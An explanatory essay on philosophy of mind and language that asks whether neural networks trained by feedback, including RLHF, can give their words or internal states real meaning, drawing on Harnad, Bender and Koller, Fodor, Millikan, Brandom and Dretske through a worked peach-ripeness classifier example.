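# Can a system trained by feedback learn what its words mean, and how could we tell?

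## What are we asking when we ask whether a trained system means what it says?

In training by feedback, an artificial system produces an output, a person or a program scores or corrects it, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make better outputs more likely. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, owe much of their usefulness to this training. After enough of it, a system can use words roughly as competent speakers do. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree over whether the words then mean anything for the system itself, or whether the training has only made its outputs acceptable to the people who read them.

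Suppose a camera over the conveyor belt in a fruit-packing plant feeds images to a neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. The network outputs "ripe" or "unripe" for each peach. A worker then cuts and tastes the peach and presses a button if the word was right, and each press counts as a reward. The first few hundred outputs are no better than chance. After several thousand peaches, the network outputs "ripe" for ripe peaches and rarely for others, even when the fruit comes from an orchard that wasn't used in training. Does the network mean *ripe* by "ripe"?

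Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, gave a reason to ask for more than a word appearing in the right places. He held that a system that reliably produces the name "horse" when a horse is in view does not yet mean "This is a horse", because it shows no command of "this", "a" or "is". It has only a fixed response to a class of things. Harnad thought the response would start to work as a symbol once the system could combine it with others by rule. For example, a learner who can pick out horses and stripes, and who is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra at first sight. The peach network falls short of that standard because it cannot use "ripe" to deny that a wax peach is ripe, or to predict that a green one will be ripe by Friday.

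### Four questions in one

"Does the peach network mean *ripe*?" can be read in at least four ways, and the answers can differ. People who argue about it may therefore be arguing about different questions.

*Does the output have a meaning in English?* It does. In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) call this conventional meaning, which is whatever stays constant about an expression across all the contexts in which people use it. The network doesn't determine this meaning. If the plant's owners replaced the label "ripe" with the French "mûr", the output would have a French meaning instead of an English one, even though every weight stayed the same.

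*Does an internal state of the network have content?* A state or an utterance has content if it represents something as being a certain way, and so can be correct or incorrect. Certain units between the camera and the screen become active when a ripe peach goes by. Their activity may represent the peach as ripe, in which case it is wrong if it occurs when the peach is hard and sour. Or it may only correlate with ripeness, as it also does with reddish skin and with an upcoming press of the button.

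*Does the system refer to something by the word?* Reference is the relation between a word or an internal state and the thing it stands for. The word "Paris" refers to the city, and arguably so does a map of Paris, to use an example from *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023). The paper uses "referential grounding" for whatever connects a representation to the thing it represents, and distinguishes it from four other things that researchers have called grounding. This question and the one about content can have different answers, because the network might have an internal state that is about ripeness while the word on the screen is only a label that an engineer attached.

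*Does the system understand?* Understanding has the highest standards of these questions, and people agree on them least. Bender and Koller define it as recovering a speaker's communicative intent, the purpose behind the words. Other writers require reasoning or conscious experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models have internal states that are about the world, but in the same paper they decline to claim that these models understand anything or know what they mean. These positions are consistent, which is easy to miss when one person says a machine obviously means "ripe" because the word is on its screen, and another replies that it has no idea what a peach is.

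### Derived and original meaning

A road sign with a picture of tumbling stones is about falling rocks because a highway authority put it there under a convention that drivers know. Without the convention and the drivers, it wouldn't be about anything. Philosophers call this derived meaning because it depends on how others interpret or use the symbol. The standard example of original meaning, which doesn't depend on others in this way, is a driver's own thought that rocks may fall. Her thought seems to be about rocks whether or not anybody interprets her brain that way.

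A thermometer is a harder case because its column rises with the temperature even when nobody looks, so part of its connection with temperature doesn't depend on us. But a thermometer hanging in full sun may show 40 degrees when the air is at 25. The reading is accurate for the temperature of the glass bulb, and we call it wrong only because we hung the thermometer there to measure the air. Whether a reading counts as an error therefore depends on the user's purpose.

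Dennett and Haugeland (1987) make the same point in *Intentionality* with a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters. A genuine quarter puts the machine into a certain physical state, and so does a good enough slug, which we count as fooling it. Now someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as American quarters, and the coins were near enough alike that a standard machine could not distinguish them. A quarter-balboa therefore puts the machine into the same state as an American quarter does, but in Panama the balboa is the right coin and the American quarter counts as a slug. This is because the machine's owners now want something different from it, although nothing inside it has changed.

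The same argument seems to apply to the peach network. Suppose an exporter buys it and uses its "ripe" output to reject fruit too soft to travel. If a sweet, firm peach triggers "ripe", that now counts as a mistake, though at the packing plant it counted as a success. But engineers designed the coin machine's test, while the network's test for ripeness came from training, in which reward strengthened whichever weights happened to produce the right word for ripe peaches. An important question is whether this history can give an internal state a meaning that the exporter can't change by putting the network to a new use.

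Philosophers dispute the distinction between original and derived meaning. Many have concluded that no artefact could have original meaning, because what an artefact is about comes from the people who made it for their own ends. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme but not really an argument. They find it most promising to treat human mental states as representations too, and to give up the intuition that these states have a special, underived aboutness. If they are right, dependence on a maker would not by itself make a machine different from us.

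### How each kind of training works

The peach network learned from reward alone, but a language model usually goes through several kinds of training. The model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). All kinds of training change the network's weights, and none adds a definition of any word. They differ in what the training signal is and where it comes from.

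**Next-token prediction** comes first and uses by far the most text. The signal is the token that actually comes next in a document, so it comes from the millions of people who wrote the documents, most of whom had no thought of training anything. Given "The peach was soft and", the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program looks up the real one and computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that token. With p at 0.2 the penalty is about 1.6, and with p at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. The network represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that tokens occurring in similar contexts end up with vectors that lie close together.

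**Supervised correction** is a form of fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. People write good answers to a set of prompts, or rewrite bad ones, and the program applies the same penalty to the tokens of the approved answer. Only the text differs, because somebody has now written it to show the model what it should have produced. The equivalent at the packing plant would be the worker typing the correct word instead of pressing a button.

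In **reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)**, the model generates two or more answers to a prompt, and a human rater picks the best one. Engineers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the usual set-up, if answer A scores d points more than answer B, the reward model's predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The language model's feedback is therefore a number from a network that stands in for the raters, with no correct answer or reason attached.

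**Automatically checked reward** replaces the reward model with a program. For code, the program may be a unit test, which checks whether the code gives the expected result on a given input. For a mathematics problem, it may compare the model's final answer with a stored solution. People wrote the test and the solution, but the program scores each new output. The model's weights then change much as in RLHF. In a common version, the strength of the push on the weights depends on how far an attempt's reward is above or below the average. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, the average reward is 0.6, so a success (reward 1) pushes the weights towards repeating that attempt with a strength of 0.4, and a failure (reward 0) pushes them away from it with a strength of 0.6.

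Next-token prediction and supervised correction train the model to imitate text that people wrote, while RLHF and automatically checked reward train it on text it produced itself. The best-known arguments against meaning in machines leave out this second kind of training.

### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad aimed his argument at the AI of his day, in which programs manipulated symbols by explicit rules that applied only to the symbols' shapes. He accepted that people can interpret such a program's symbols systematically, but he thought the meaning came from the people, just as the meaning of a printed book comes from its readers. He drew this point from John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers Chinese messages by following rules, without knowing any Chinese. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could come to have meaning for the system itself, when it can explain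 each symbol only with other symbols.

Harnad's illustration is a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, in two versions. In the first, you must learn Chinese as a second language from that dictionary alone. You look up a string of characters, find other strings, look those up, and never arrive at what anything means. Harnad thought this difficult but perhaps not hopeless, because codebreakers do something close to it using a first language and their knowledge of the world. In the second version, you must learn Chinese as your *first* language from the dictionary, which he thought impossible. He added that even the whole of Chinese literature would not help. He was also not satisfied with the reply that one need only connect the symbols to the world in the right way, since finding the right way is most of the problem.

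Older programs used symbols, but language models compute with vectors, which training shapes to reflect how words are used. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the worry about meaning still applies, because these patterns of use relate words only to other words.

Bender and Koller restated the worry for language models with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and starts replying in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to send in response to similar-looking messages.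 Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice, but the octopus can't give any. Bender and Koller say that when the octopus's messages did work, it was because A gave them meaning.

The story rests on an argument about data. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation that pairs an expression with a communicative intent, which lies outside language. A learner trained only on expressions gets one half of each pair, and they conclude that no number of these halves contains enough signal to recover the pairing. They argue that it would be just as absurd to expect a model trained on Java programs, without any inputs or outputs, to run one.

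They also predicted that the octopus would eventually give itself away, and this prediction has held up less well. When they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière observed that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. They therefore retell the story with an octopus that nobody ever catches, and they grant that its messages still seem, intuitively, to have no meaning of their own. Better answers do not refute the argument about data, though, in part because many of the models that give them have learned from more than overheard text.

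The octopus only listens while it learns. It can check its guesses against B's next message, much as in next-token prediction, but nobody judges the messages it writes. (A's replies after the cable is cut could serve as feedback, but Bender and Koller do not have the octopus learn from them.) The reader of the dictionary gets no such feedback either. More recent work can also leave it out. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) conclude that language models get around the symbol grounding problem, rather than solving it, by drawing on text that people have already connected to the world. The training process they model runs from human writing to tokens to a dataset to a finished model, with no separate step for responding to what the model produces.

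Harnad's proposed solution includes feedback. A network receives sensory images and feedback that gives their names, and it adjusts its weights until it finds the features that distinguish, for example, horses from everything they could be confused with. Bender and Koller also allow for feedback. They say their argument does not cover systems trained on data that goes beyond form, and they concede that a learner might conceivably learn the meaning of Java from unit tests, provided its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

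Suppose a Chinese speaker sits beside the reader of the dictionary and nods at each well-chosen sentence. The nods depend on what the speaker knows about peaches, horses and the rest of the world, so they add something that the dictionary lacks. To the reader, though, a nod is one more mark that accompanies some strings of characters and not others. A text-only language model trained by RLHF is in a similar position, since it receives feedback on its sentences but, unlike the peach network, has no camera pointed at the things they describe.

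## What must connect a word to a thing?

The peach network is causally connected to peaches through its camera, and this connection may make some of its internal states be about ripe peaches. Some philosophers have spent about fifty years trying to develop a working theory of how causal connections could give states their meaning. Others have argued that meaning depends on something else, such as a concept's relations to other concepts or the rules of a community. The theories require different links between a word and a thing, and feedback on a system's outputs could create some of these links much more easily than others.

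### Whatever causes the state

In the simplest version, the crude causal theory, a state represents cats if and only if cats, and nothing else, cause it. This leaves no room for misrepresentation, where a state's content doesn't match how things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who has a kind of belief that cats usually cause. One day a small fox causes it. Joan seems to have mistaken a fox for a cat, but on the crude theory a state's causes determine its content. The content is therefore "a cat or a small fox", and Joan is right. The theory rules out every other mistake in the same way, because anything that triggers the state becomes part of what the state is about.

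The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this famous as the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a disjunction, a list joined by "or". If a wax peach activates the same units in the network as a ripe one, their activity means "ripe peach or wax peach". The list can also include causes that look nothing like the real thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives examples of what could trigger a person's "dog" state, including a drug, an electrode in the brain, and the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" Even when a real dog is the cause, the pattern of light that it casts on the retina is a cause too, and the crude theory gives no reason to choose the dog over the pattern as the meaning.

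Feedback could easily create the link that the crude theory requires, since reward changes which things activate which units. But the theory implies that the network's state can never be wrong, whereas the worker at the packing plant withholds the reward because "ripe" was wrong. On this theory, training produces only an indicator, an internal state that reliably correlates with some condition in the world. Spots on Colleen's skin indicate measles only if she has measles, but the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning when she is well. A theory of content has to explain how an internal state can also keep its meaning when it is false.

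One repair is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions. Joan doesn't mistake foxes for cats up close in good light, so only cats would count. Dennis Stampe proposed something like this in 1977. Fodor objected that even if the state means "cat" in good light, we still need a reason to think it means "cat" at dusk. It might mean "cat" in good light and "cat or fox" in bad light, and then Joan would not be wrong when a fox causes it at dusk. Fred Dretske looked for that reason in how a creature learns to use the state, and Fodor looked for it in how the causes relate to one another.

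### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Foxes trigger Joan's "cat" state only because cats do. If cats stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too, since a fox only ever did so by passing for a cat. If foxes stopped triggering it, perhaps because Joan had learned to recognise them, cats would carry on as before. Fodor used this asymmetry to define content. A state means *cat* if

- it is a law that cats cause the state;
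- anything else that causes the state does so only because cats do, and cats don't depend on it in return;
- this dependence holds at the present moment, whatever its history.

The last condition rules out cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but nobody wants to say that salivation means *food*. Fodor therefore required that breaking the word's link with cats would immediately break its link with foxes.

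This is a problem for the idea that feedback supplies the link, because feedback contributes a history. The peach network outputs "ripe" for a wax peach because reward once strengthened its response to ripe ones, but only dependence in the network's present structure counts. Suppose that it responds to wax peaches and ripe peaches through the same features, a red blush and a certain outline. Then whatever stops it responding to one will stop it responding to the other, and the dependence runs both ways. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised this problem with jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't tell apart and called "jade". On Fodor's conditions, a state that both minerals trigger can't mean *jadeite*, because neither link is more basic than the other. Feedback might still leave the network with a structure in which the asymmetry holds, but nothing in the training procedure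 tests whether it does.

The main difficulty is explaining why the asymmetry should hold. Physically, Joan's "cat" state is some neurons firing, and many things could make those neurons fire whether or not cats do. The natural explanation for why the foxes' link to the state depends on the cats' link is that the state means *cat* and Joan mistakes the fox for one, but this assumes the meaning that Fodor wanted the dependence to explain. A defender can reply that Fodor's conditions concern only which causal links would survive if others were lost, and that these facts are the same whatever explains them. This answers the charge of circularity but not the objection about the electrode, which would trigger the state even if cats never had. If nearly any brain state can be triggered that way, hardly any state meets Fodor's conditions.

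### What the state is for

A heart has the function of pumping blood, and it keeps that function during a heart attack, which is why we can say it is failing. Many philosophers think functions of this kind can solve the problem of error. On their view, called teleosemantics, a state's content depends on its selected function, which is whatever the state does that explains why evolution, learning or training kept it. Because a state can have a function without performing it, it can have a content and still be false.

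Ruth Millikan's version has two parties, a producer that makes a representation and a consumer that responds to it. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers nearby dive for cover. Millikan works out what the splash means by asking what had to be true on the past occasions when diving after a splash helped beavers survive. There had to be danger nearby at the time, so that is what the splash means. A splash at another place or time means that there is danger near that place at that time. In the same way, the length and direction of a honeybee's dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar, so a dance can be meaningful even if no bee has performed it before.

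Suppose a beaver slaps the water because of a floating log, and the others dive and waste some energy. On the crude causal theory, the log would be part of what a splash means. On Millikan's theory, the splash still means *danger* and is false, because logs don't help explain why beavers came to dive at splashes.

A call can mean *eagle* even if most uses of it are false alarms. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, imagines that vervet monkeys make most of their "eagle" calls in response to clouds and aeroplanes. A monkey that looks up at a cloud loses a moment, but one that misses an eagle can die, so a call that is usually false may still be worth having. It means *eagle* because only the real eagles explain the benefit of looking up. In Papineau's general rule, a consumer responds to a representation R with some behaviour B, which serves an end E, and the content of R is the condition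 C that ensures that B achieves E.

The producer and consumer of a signal can also be parts of one animal. When something small and dark moves past a frog, the frog's visual system produces a signal, and the system that controls its tongue responds by snapping. On Millikan's account, the signal isn't about the light on the frog's retina, because light doesn't feed the frog.

Fodor used the same frog to raise an objection. Suppose that where the frog's ancestors lived, flies were the only small, dark, moving things. Then snapping at flies was exactly as useful to them as snapping at small, dark, moving things, and natural selection seems unable to settle which of the two the signal represents. The choice matters when the frog snaps at a speck of dirt blowing past, because the signal is false if it means *fly* but true if it means *something small, dark and moving*.

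Papineau replies that the signal's content is the condition under which snapping succeeds, and that a frog gains nothing by catching dirt. He recognizes that catching a fly is also useless unless the frog swallows and digests it, but says those are the jobs of other organs. The prey-catching system's specific job is to catch flying insects, so the signal represents a flying insect. On Millikan's theory, it represents *frog food* instead. Karen Neander concluded that it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's eyes cannot detect nourishment and evolution can't have selected a sensitivity that no frog ever had. All three share the same basic idea, but each gives a different definite answer. Appealing to functions explains how a signal can be wrong, but does not by itself settle when it is wrong.

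Feedback fits this theory more naturally than the others here. Papineau counts some learning as a form of selection. A learning process keeps some responses and drops others, and the ones it keeps have the function of producing the effects for which it kept them. Training by reward appears to fit that description. The peach network also has something like a consumer in its later layers, which turn the activity of earlier units into a word on the screen. But ripe peaches and presses of the button went together throughout training, much as flies and small, dark, moving things do in Fodor's pond. If training did select for something, we still need to know which of the two it was.

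### Relations between concepts

All the theories so far assume that a state gets its meaning from a connection with the thing it represents. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject this as a general rule. "Justice" has no obvious object to connect to, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one. Even "postage stamp" is less tied to its objects than it seems. A stamp could be made of clear glass, too small to see, or larger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants could make stamps out of pheromones. Nobody thinks of these when learning the word, yet we recognise each of them as a stamp. All of them are, roughly, things you buy and attach to a letter to get it delivered.

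Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a concept's meaning comes mainly from its conceptual role, which is its relations to other concepts. They borrow an example from the philosopher Ned Block, the equation f = ma. The equation states how force, mass and acceleration are related without exactly defining any of them, and a student who knows little else about them can still use it to think. A concept's meaning changes when the concepts related to it change. For example, once people could pay by credit card, everyone knew they could buy stamps with one.

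On this view, a language model has part of the meaning of "stamp" if its internal states for stamps, letters and delivery affect one another roughly as ours do. Piantadosi and Hill think that a model could learn such relations from text because human concepts produced the text, as one can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. As evidence they cite Abdou and colleagues, who found that a model trained only on text had recovered much of how colours are arranged by similarity. They also insist that nobody can tell what a system means from its training data or objective, and that one has to look at how its internal states relate to each other.

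Feedback is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a word to have meaning. It might give some words all of their meaning. A symbol means *and* if it combines with the symbols for *true* and *false* in the right way, and a program that checks answers in logic could reward a network until its symbol does this. But next-token prediction might produce the same relations before any feedback, and rewarding pleasant-sounding answers might not produce them at all.

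The serious objection is that a set of relations can be coherent without being about anything. Harnad's example is a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, which relates words to other words. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes a similar objection to inferentialism, the view that a word's meaning lies in the inferences it figures in. It argues that some words must still connect with the world through perception and action, for example when someone points and says "this is a cat". Piantadosi and Hill reply that they treat reference as one optional part of conceptual role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. Bender and Koller's octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but the word "water" had meaning for people before they knew that water is H₂O.

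This account works well for "justice" and "prime number" but less well for "ripe", because we mainly want that word for picking out the ripe peaches. The comparison with water is also weak, because people who knew no chemistry still drank water and washed in it, whereas the octopus has no contact with coconuts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists Piantadosi and Hill's position as one of three replies to the sceptics. Another is that a speaker can take over a word's reference from a community. This idea goes back to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, and it would let the octopus's word refer to coconuts. The third is to study the models' representations instead of relying on thought experiments.

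### What the speaker intends

Bender and Koller defined meaning through communicative intent. Paul Grice gave the classic account of meaning as intention in 1948. He held that a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to affect an audience in some way, and intends this to happen because the audience recognises that intention. Suppose a fruit seller sees you reach for a peach, catches your eye and shakes his head. He wants you to believe that the peach isn't ripe, and he expects you to believe it because you can see that he is trying to tell you. If you had only seen him bite into the peach and wince, you would still have learned that it wasn't ripe, but he would not have meant that by wincing.

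The objection to Grice is that intentions have content too. The seller's intention is about this peach and its ripeness, and Grice did not explain how it comes to be about them. His defenders can accept this. Most causal theorists assume that thoughts have content first and that words get their meaning from thoughts. If so, one of the other theories could explain the content of the seller's intention, and Grice's could explain how a shake of the head comes to express it. A machine would then need states with content, including intentions towards an audience.

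RLHF comes close to meeting the first half of Grice's definition, because it rewards text for its effect on an audience, namely the rater's preference. It doesn't require the second half, that the speaker intend the audience to recognise the intention. An answer earns the same reward whether the rater prefers it because it is friendly or because she has grasped what the model was trying to tell her. Piantadosi and Hill think large models probably already do a kind of implicit planning, which includes some evaluation of what their words will bring about. If they are right, the models may have something like goals when they produce text. That still falls short of Grice's standard, since someone can plan an effect on people without intending them to recognise the plan, as a pickpocket does when he distracts his victim.

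### Answering for what one says

Ludwig Wittgenstein denied that anything inside a single speaker could determine the correct use of a word. Using a word correctly means following a rule, and he argued through many examples that rules exist only within a shared practice. Wilfrid Sellars added that to report that something is green, a speaker must be able to give and assess reasons for saying so, as well as respond reliably to green things.

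Robert Brandom worked these ideas into a detailed theory, which *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies to language models. For Brandom, to assert something is to make a move in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. Suppose a friend tells you that the peaches in her kitchen are ripe. You now take her to be committed to that claim, so she can't go on to say that they are as hard as apples. You may ask how she knows, and if she has just eaten one, you treat her as entitled to the claim. If the peaches turn out to be hard, you expect her to take it back. She keeps track of your commitments and entitlements in the same way. Brandom calls this scorekeeping and thinks that a sentence's role in it gives the sentence its meaning.

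Brandom also denies that these norms are only regularities in what people do. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) explains that he thinks this view would lose the difference between what people do and what is correct. His objection resembles the disjunction problem. If a speaker's habits determine what she means, and she regularly calls small foxes "cats", then she is never wrong to do so.

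But a community can also have bad habits. Suppose everyone in a valley calls hard, sour peaches ripe. If the community's attitudes settle what is correct, it's difficult to see how the whole valley could be wrong, and the problem of error returns on a larger scale. A defender of Brandom can answer that members of a practice don't treat agreement as settling what is correct. Any one of them can cut open a peach, challenge what all the others accept and demand their reasons, so members can correct the whole community from within. This may not satisfy someone who thinks the peaches were already unripe before anyone challenged the others.

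A rater's correction goes only one way, although it looks like part of an exchange of reasons. The rater lowers a score and the model's weights change, but nobody asks the model to withdraw its claim, and the model can't hold the rater to anything. *Asymmetric Communication* describes a similar gap between contributing text to a conversation and taking part in the exchange of reasons. Chatbots give reasons when users ask and often take claims back under pressure, so training can evidently produce the behaviour. But whether a chatbot thereby has commitments depends partly on whether other speakers treat it as answerable for what it said, and rewarding its outputs doesn't settle that.

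### The theories compared

| Theory | Link between word or state and thing | Could feedback on outputs supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | The thing causes the state | Yes, but the state could then never be wrong |
| Asymmetric dependence | Other things cause the state only because this thing does | Only by leaving the system with a structure in which this now holds |
| Selected function | Evolution, learning or training kept the state because of the benefit when it corresponded to the thing | Yes, if training counts as selection, though what it selected for may be unclear |
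| Conceptual role | The state relates to other states as the concept relates to other concepts; a link to the thing is optional | In part, and for logical words perhaps completely; predicting text might do it too |
| Communicative intention | The speaker intends an audience to recognise what she is trying to convey about the thing | Not directly, since reward depends on the effect and not on how it came about |
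| Norms of a community | Speakers hold one another answerable for what they say about the thing | It can teach the behaviour, but not make others treat the system as answerable |

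## Can reward give an internal state a meaning?

The American philosopher Fred Dretske worked out the most detailed argument that reward can give an internal state a meaning. He began it in a 1986 paper, "Misrepresentation", and developed it in his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988). His main example is a rat in a box with a light and a lever. Pressing the lever produces food, but only while the light is on. At first the rat presses the lever by accident, and after some training it presses whenever the light comes on. Dretske thought that by then some state of the rat's brain means that the light is on. His argument has four steps:

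1. Before training, some state of the rat's brain already indicates that the light is on, because it occurs when the light is on and not otherwise.
2. Reward links this state to pressing the lever, and does so because the state indicates the light.
3. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating the light.
4. Things can fail to perform their functions. The state can therefore occur when the light is off, and it then misrepresents the light as being on.

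Step 1 is easy to meet, since indicators are everywhere. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, give the example of a tree's unusually wide fifth ring, which indicates that the tree grew fast that year and, in a dry region, may also indicate that the year was wet. They add that neuroscientists have long known of brain states that vary with what an animal sees or feels. But an indicator, like Colleen's measles spots, can't be wrong.

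Step 3 is meant to make error possible. An engineer builds a strip of two metals into a thermostat because the strip bends as the temperature changes, and this gives the strip the job of indicating temperature. The job comes from the engineer's purposes, so any meaning it brings is derived. Dretske wanted a case with the same structure but with no designer choosing the part. In the rat, reward does the wiring. (Engineers do choose what counts as a reward for the peach network, and some people conclude that its functions are only derived from theirs.)

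Learning also helps explain thoughts that natural selection seems unable to explain. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* describes the common objection that theories like Millikan's can't account for thoughts about things that had no relevance in our evolutionary past. For example, many people have learned to recognise credit cards, though none of our ancestors survived by recognising one.

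### Why the thermostat opens the garage door

The argument depends mostly on the word "because" in step 2. To explain it, Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause. A triggering cause is regularly followed by its effect. *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004) defines a structuring cause as an event that causes a triggering cause to produce its effect.

Lockery and Stich illustrate this with a friend's garage door that opens as the day gets warmer. The heat bends the strip in a thermostat, the strip closes a circuit, and a motor lifts the door. This explains what triggered the door, but not why anyone connected a thermostat to a garage door instead of a furnace. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in hot weather, or did it as a joke.

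We can ask both kinds of question about the rat. A neuroscientist could in principle trace every event from the light on the retina to the movement of the paw without mentioning meaning. But why does this brain state move the paw towards the lever instead of making the rat scratch its ear? In training, the rat was rewarded for pressing the lever only when the light was on, which was also when this state occurred. So what the state indicates is part of why the rat's brain now works as it does.

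Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, objected that the state acquires its function, and so its meaning, only by coming to cause the lever press, so its meaning can't explain why it came to do that. The earlier correlation explains it instead. This is a serious problem for Dretske, who wanted to show that what we believe helps to explain what we do. According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), other critics complained that he explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, when they wanted to know how meaning matters to each single movement. Neither objection shows that the state has no meaning, since reward might give a state a meaning that has little or no effect on behavior.

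Ludwig also doubted that such a state is much like a belief. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may do nothing, insult you back, or plan revenge, depending on what else I believe and want. But Dretske's state gets its content by causing one kind of movement. The peach network has the same limitation as the rat, since its internal state only puts a word on a screen. At most, then, Dretske's argument gives such a state a very simple content. The theory also implies that we couldn't explain the actions of a person who came into existence five minutes ago by citing her reasons, which Ludwig found plainly false.

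### Two units and two buttons

We can check step 2 with an example. The worker at the packing plant has two buttons. When the network says "ripe", the worker tastes the peach and presses +1 if it is ripe or −1 if it isn't. The network can also stay silent, which earns 0. Half of the peaches are ripe.

Two of the network's units matter here. The blush unit is active when a peach has a red blush, and 90 per cent of those peaches are ripe. The leaf unit is active when a peach still has a leaf on its stem, and 50 per cent of those are ripe. To keep things simple, suppose that no peach activates both units. If a peach has probability p of being ripe, the expected reward for saying "ripe" is

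p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

This comes to 0.8 when the blush unit is active and 0 when the leaf unit is active.

Each unit has a link to the word "ripe" with some strength w. When the unit is active, the network says "ripe" with probability q = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)). Both links start at w = 0, so q is 0.5. In a simple reinforcement learning algorithm with a step size of 1, each "ripe" changes w by the reward times (1 − q). At the start, a right answer adds 0.5 to w and a wrong one subtracts 0.5, while silence changes nothing. The average change per peach is

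q × (1 − q) × (2p − 1),

which at the start is 0.2 for the blush unit and 0 for the leaf unit. If we apply the average change a hundred times, the network ends up saying "ripe" for about 99 per cent of blushing peaches. The leaf unit's link may drift up or down by luck, but training doesn't push it either way.

The two links started at the same strength and led to the same word, under the same rules for reward. They differed only in how often the peach was ripe when each link's unit was active. If the leafy peaches had been the ones that were ripe 90 per cent of the time, training would have strengthened the leaf unit's link instead. So the blush unit now produces "ripe" because of what it indicates, as step 2 requires.

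But this depends on how common ripe peaches are and how large the rewards are. In an orchard where 90 per cent of peaches are ripe, a unit that fired at random would also have an expected reward of 0.8, and training would strengthen its link just as fast, even though its firing would indicate nothing about ripeness. If a right answer earned +9 and a wrong one still earned −1, the expected reward would be 10p − 1, which is 4 per peach even for the leaf unit. Training would then teach the network to say "ripe" for nearly every peach. Dretske's argument therefore needs more than a strong link between a state and a rewarded word. The link has to be strong because a peach is more likely to be ripe when the state occurs than peaches are in general.

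### When does a mistake become a mistake?

The blush unit also fires on unripe peaches 10 per cent of the time. Under Dretske's strict definition, a state indicates a condition only if, given normal background conditions, the condition is certain to hold when the state occurs. The unit therefore indicates a red blush rather than ripeness, and during training it fired only when a blush was present. It could misrepresent a peach only under new conditions, such as a red lamp installed over the conveyor belt.

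Buckner (2022) presents this as a dilemma in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*. The strict definition picks out a definite content, but it doesn't fit how learning works, because learners constantly make mistakes and rarely get a perfect signal from the world. If we relax the definition, a state can be wrong even during training, but it then indicates many things to different degrees. Several of these can correlate with the reward, so we again face the choice Fodor posed about the frog.

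We can improve the relaxed definition by asking what the reward depended on. The worker pressed +1 for ripe peaches and −1 for unripe ones, whether or not they had a blush, so the reward depended only on ripeness. This is a good reason to say that training selected the blush unit for indicating ripeness. Mismatches between the unit and ripeness during training then count as errors, or at least the later ones do.

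Dretske held that a state acquires its meaning at the moment when what it indicates becomes relevant to explaining what it does. This moment is hard to find in the training of the peach network. One correct answer strengthens the blush unit's link by 0.5, but one lucky guess strengthens the leaf unit's link by the same amount. If the network says "ripe" for ten leafy peaches, there is about a 1 in 18 chance that it is right at least eight times, a record much like that of a useful unit. It becomes clear only over a longer run that correlation, and not luck, explains why one link is strong.

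I don't think a vague starting point prevents an internal state from gaining a meaning through reward, because there is also no exact moment when a path across a field becomes a path.

A more serious problem is that learning may never stop. Buckner points out that people keep improving their skills for decades, so there is no clear line between a training period, when errors help form the content, and a later period, when they only violate it. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that appealing to learning fails to establish that misrepresentation is possible at all.

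Buckner's solution is that a state represents whatever it tends to track better over time as the learner corrects its own errors. An early mistake can then count as a mistake because later corrections would move the system away from it. However, Buckner requires the learner itself to detect the error, by predicting what it will sense and comparing the prediction with what happens. The worker detects the peach network's errors, and the network receives only a number. The network would come closer to Buckner's standard if it predicted how soft each peach would feel to a robotic gripper and learned from the difference between its prediction and what the gripper sensed.

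### The light, the switch and the food

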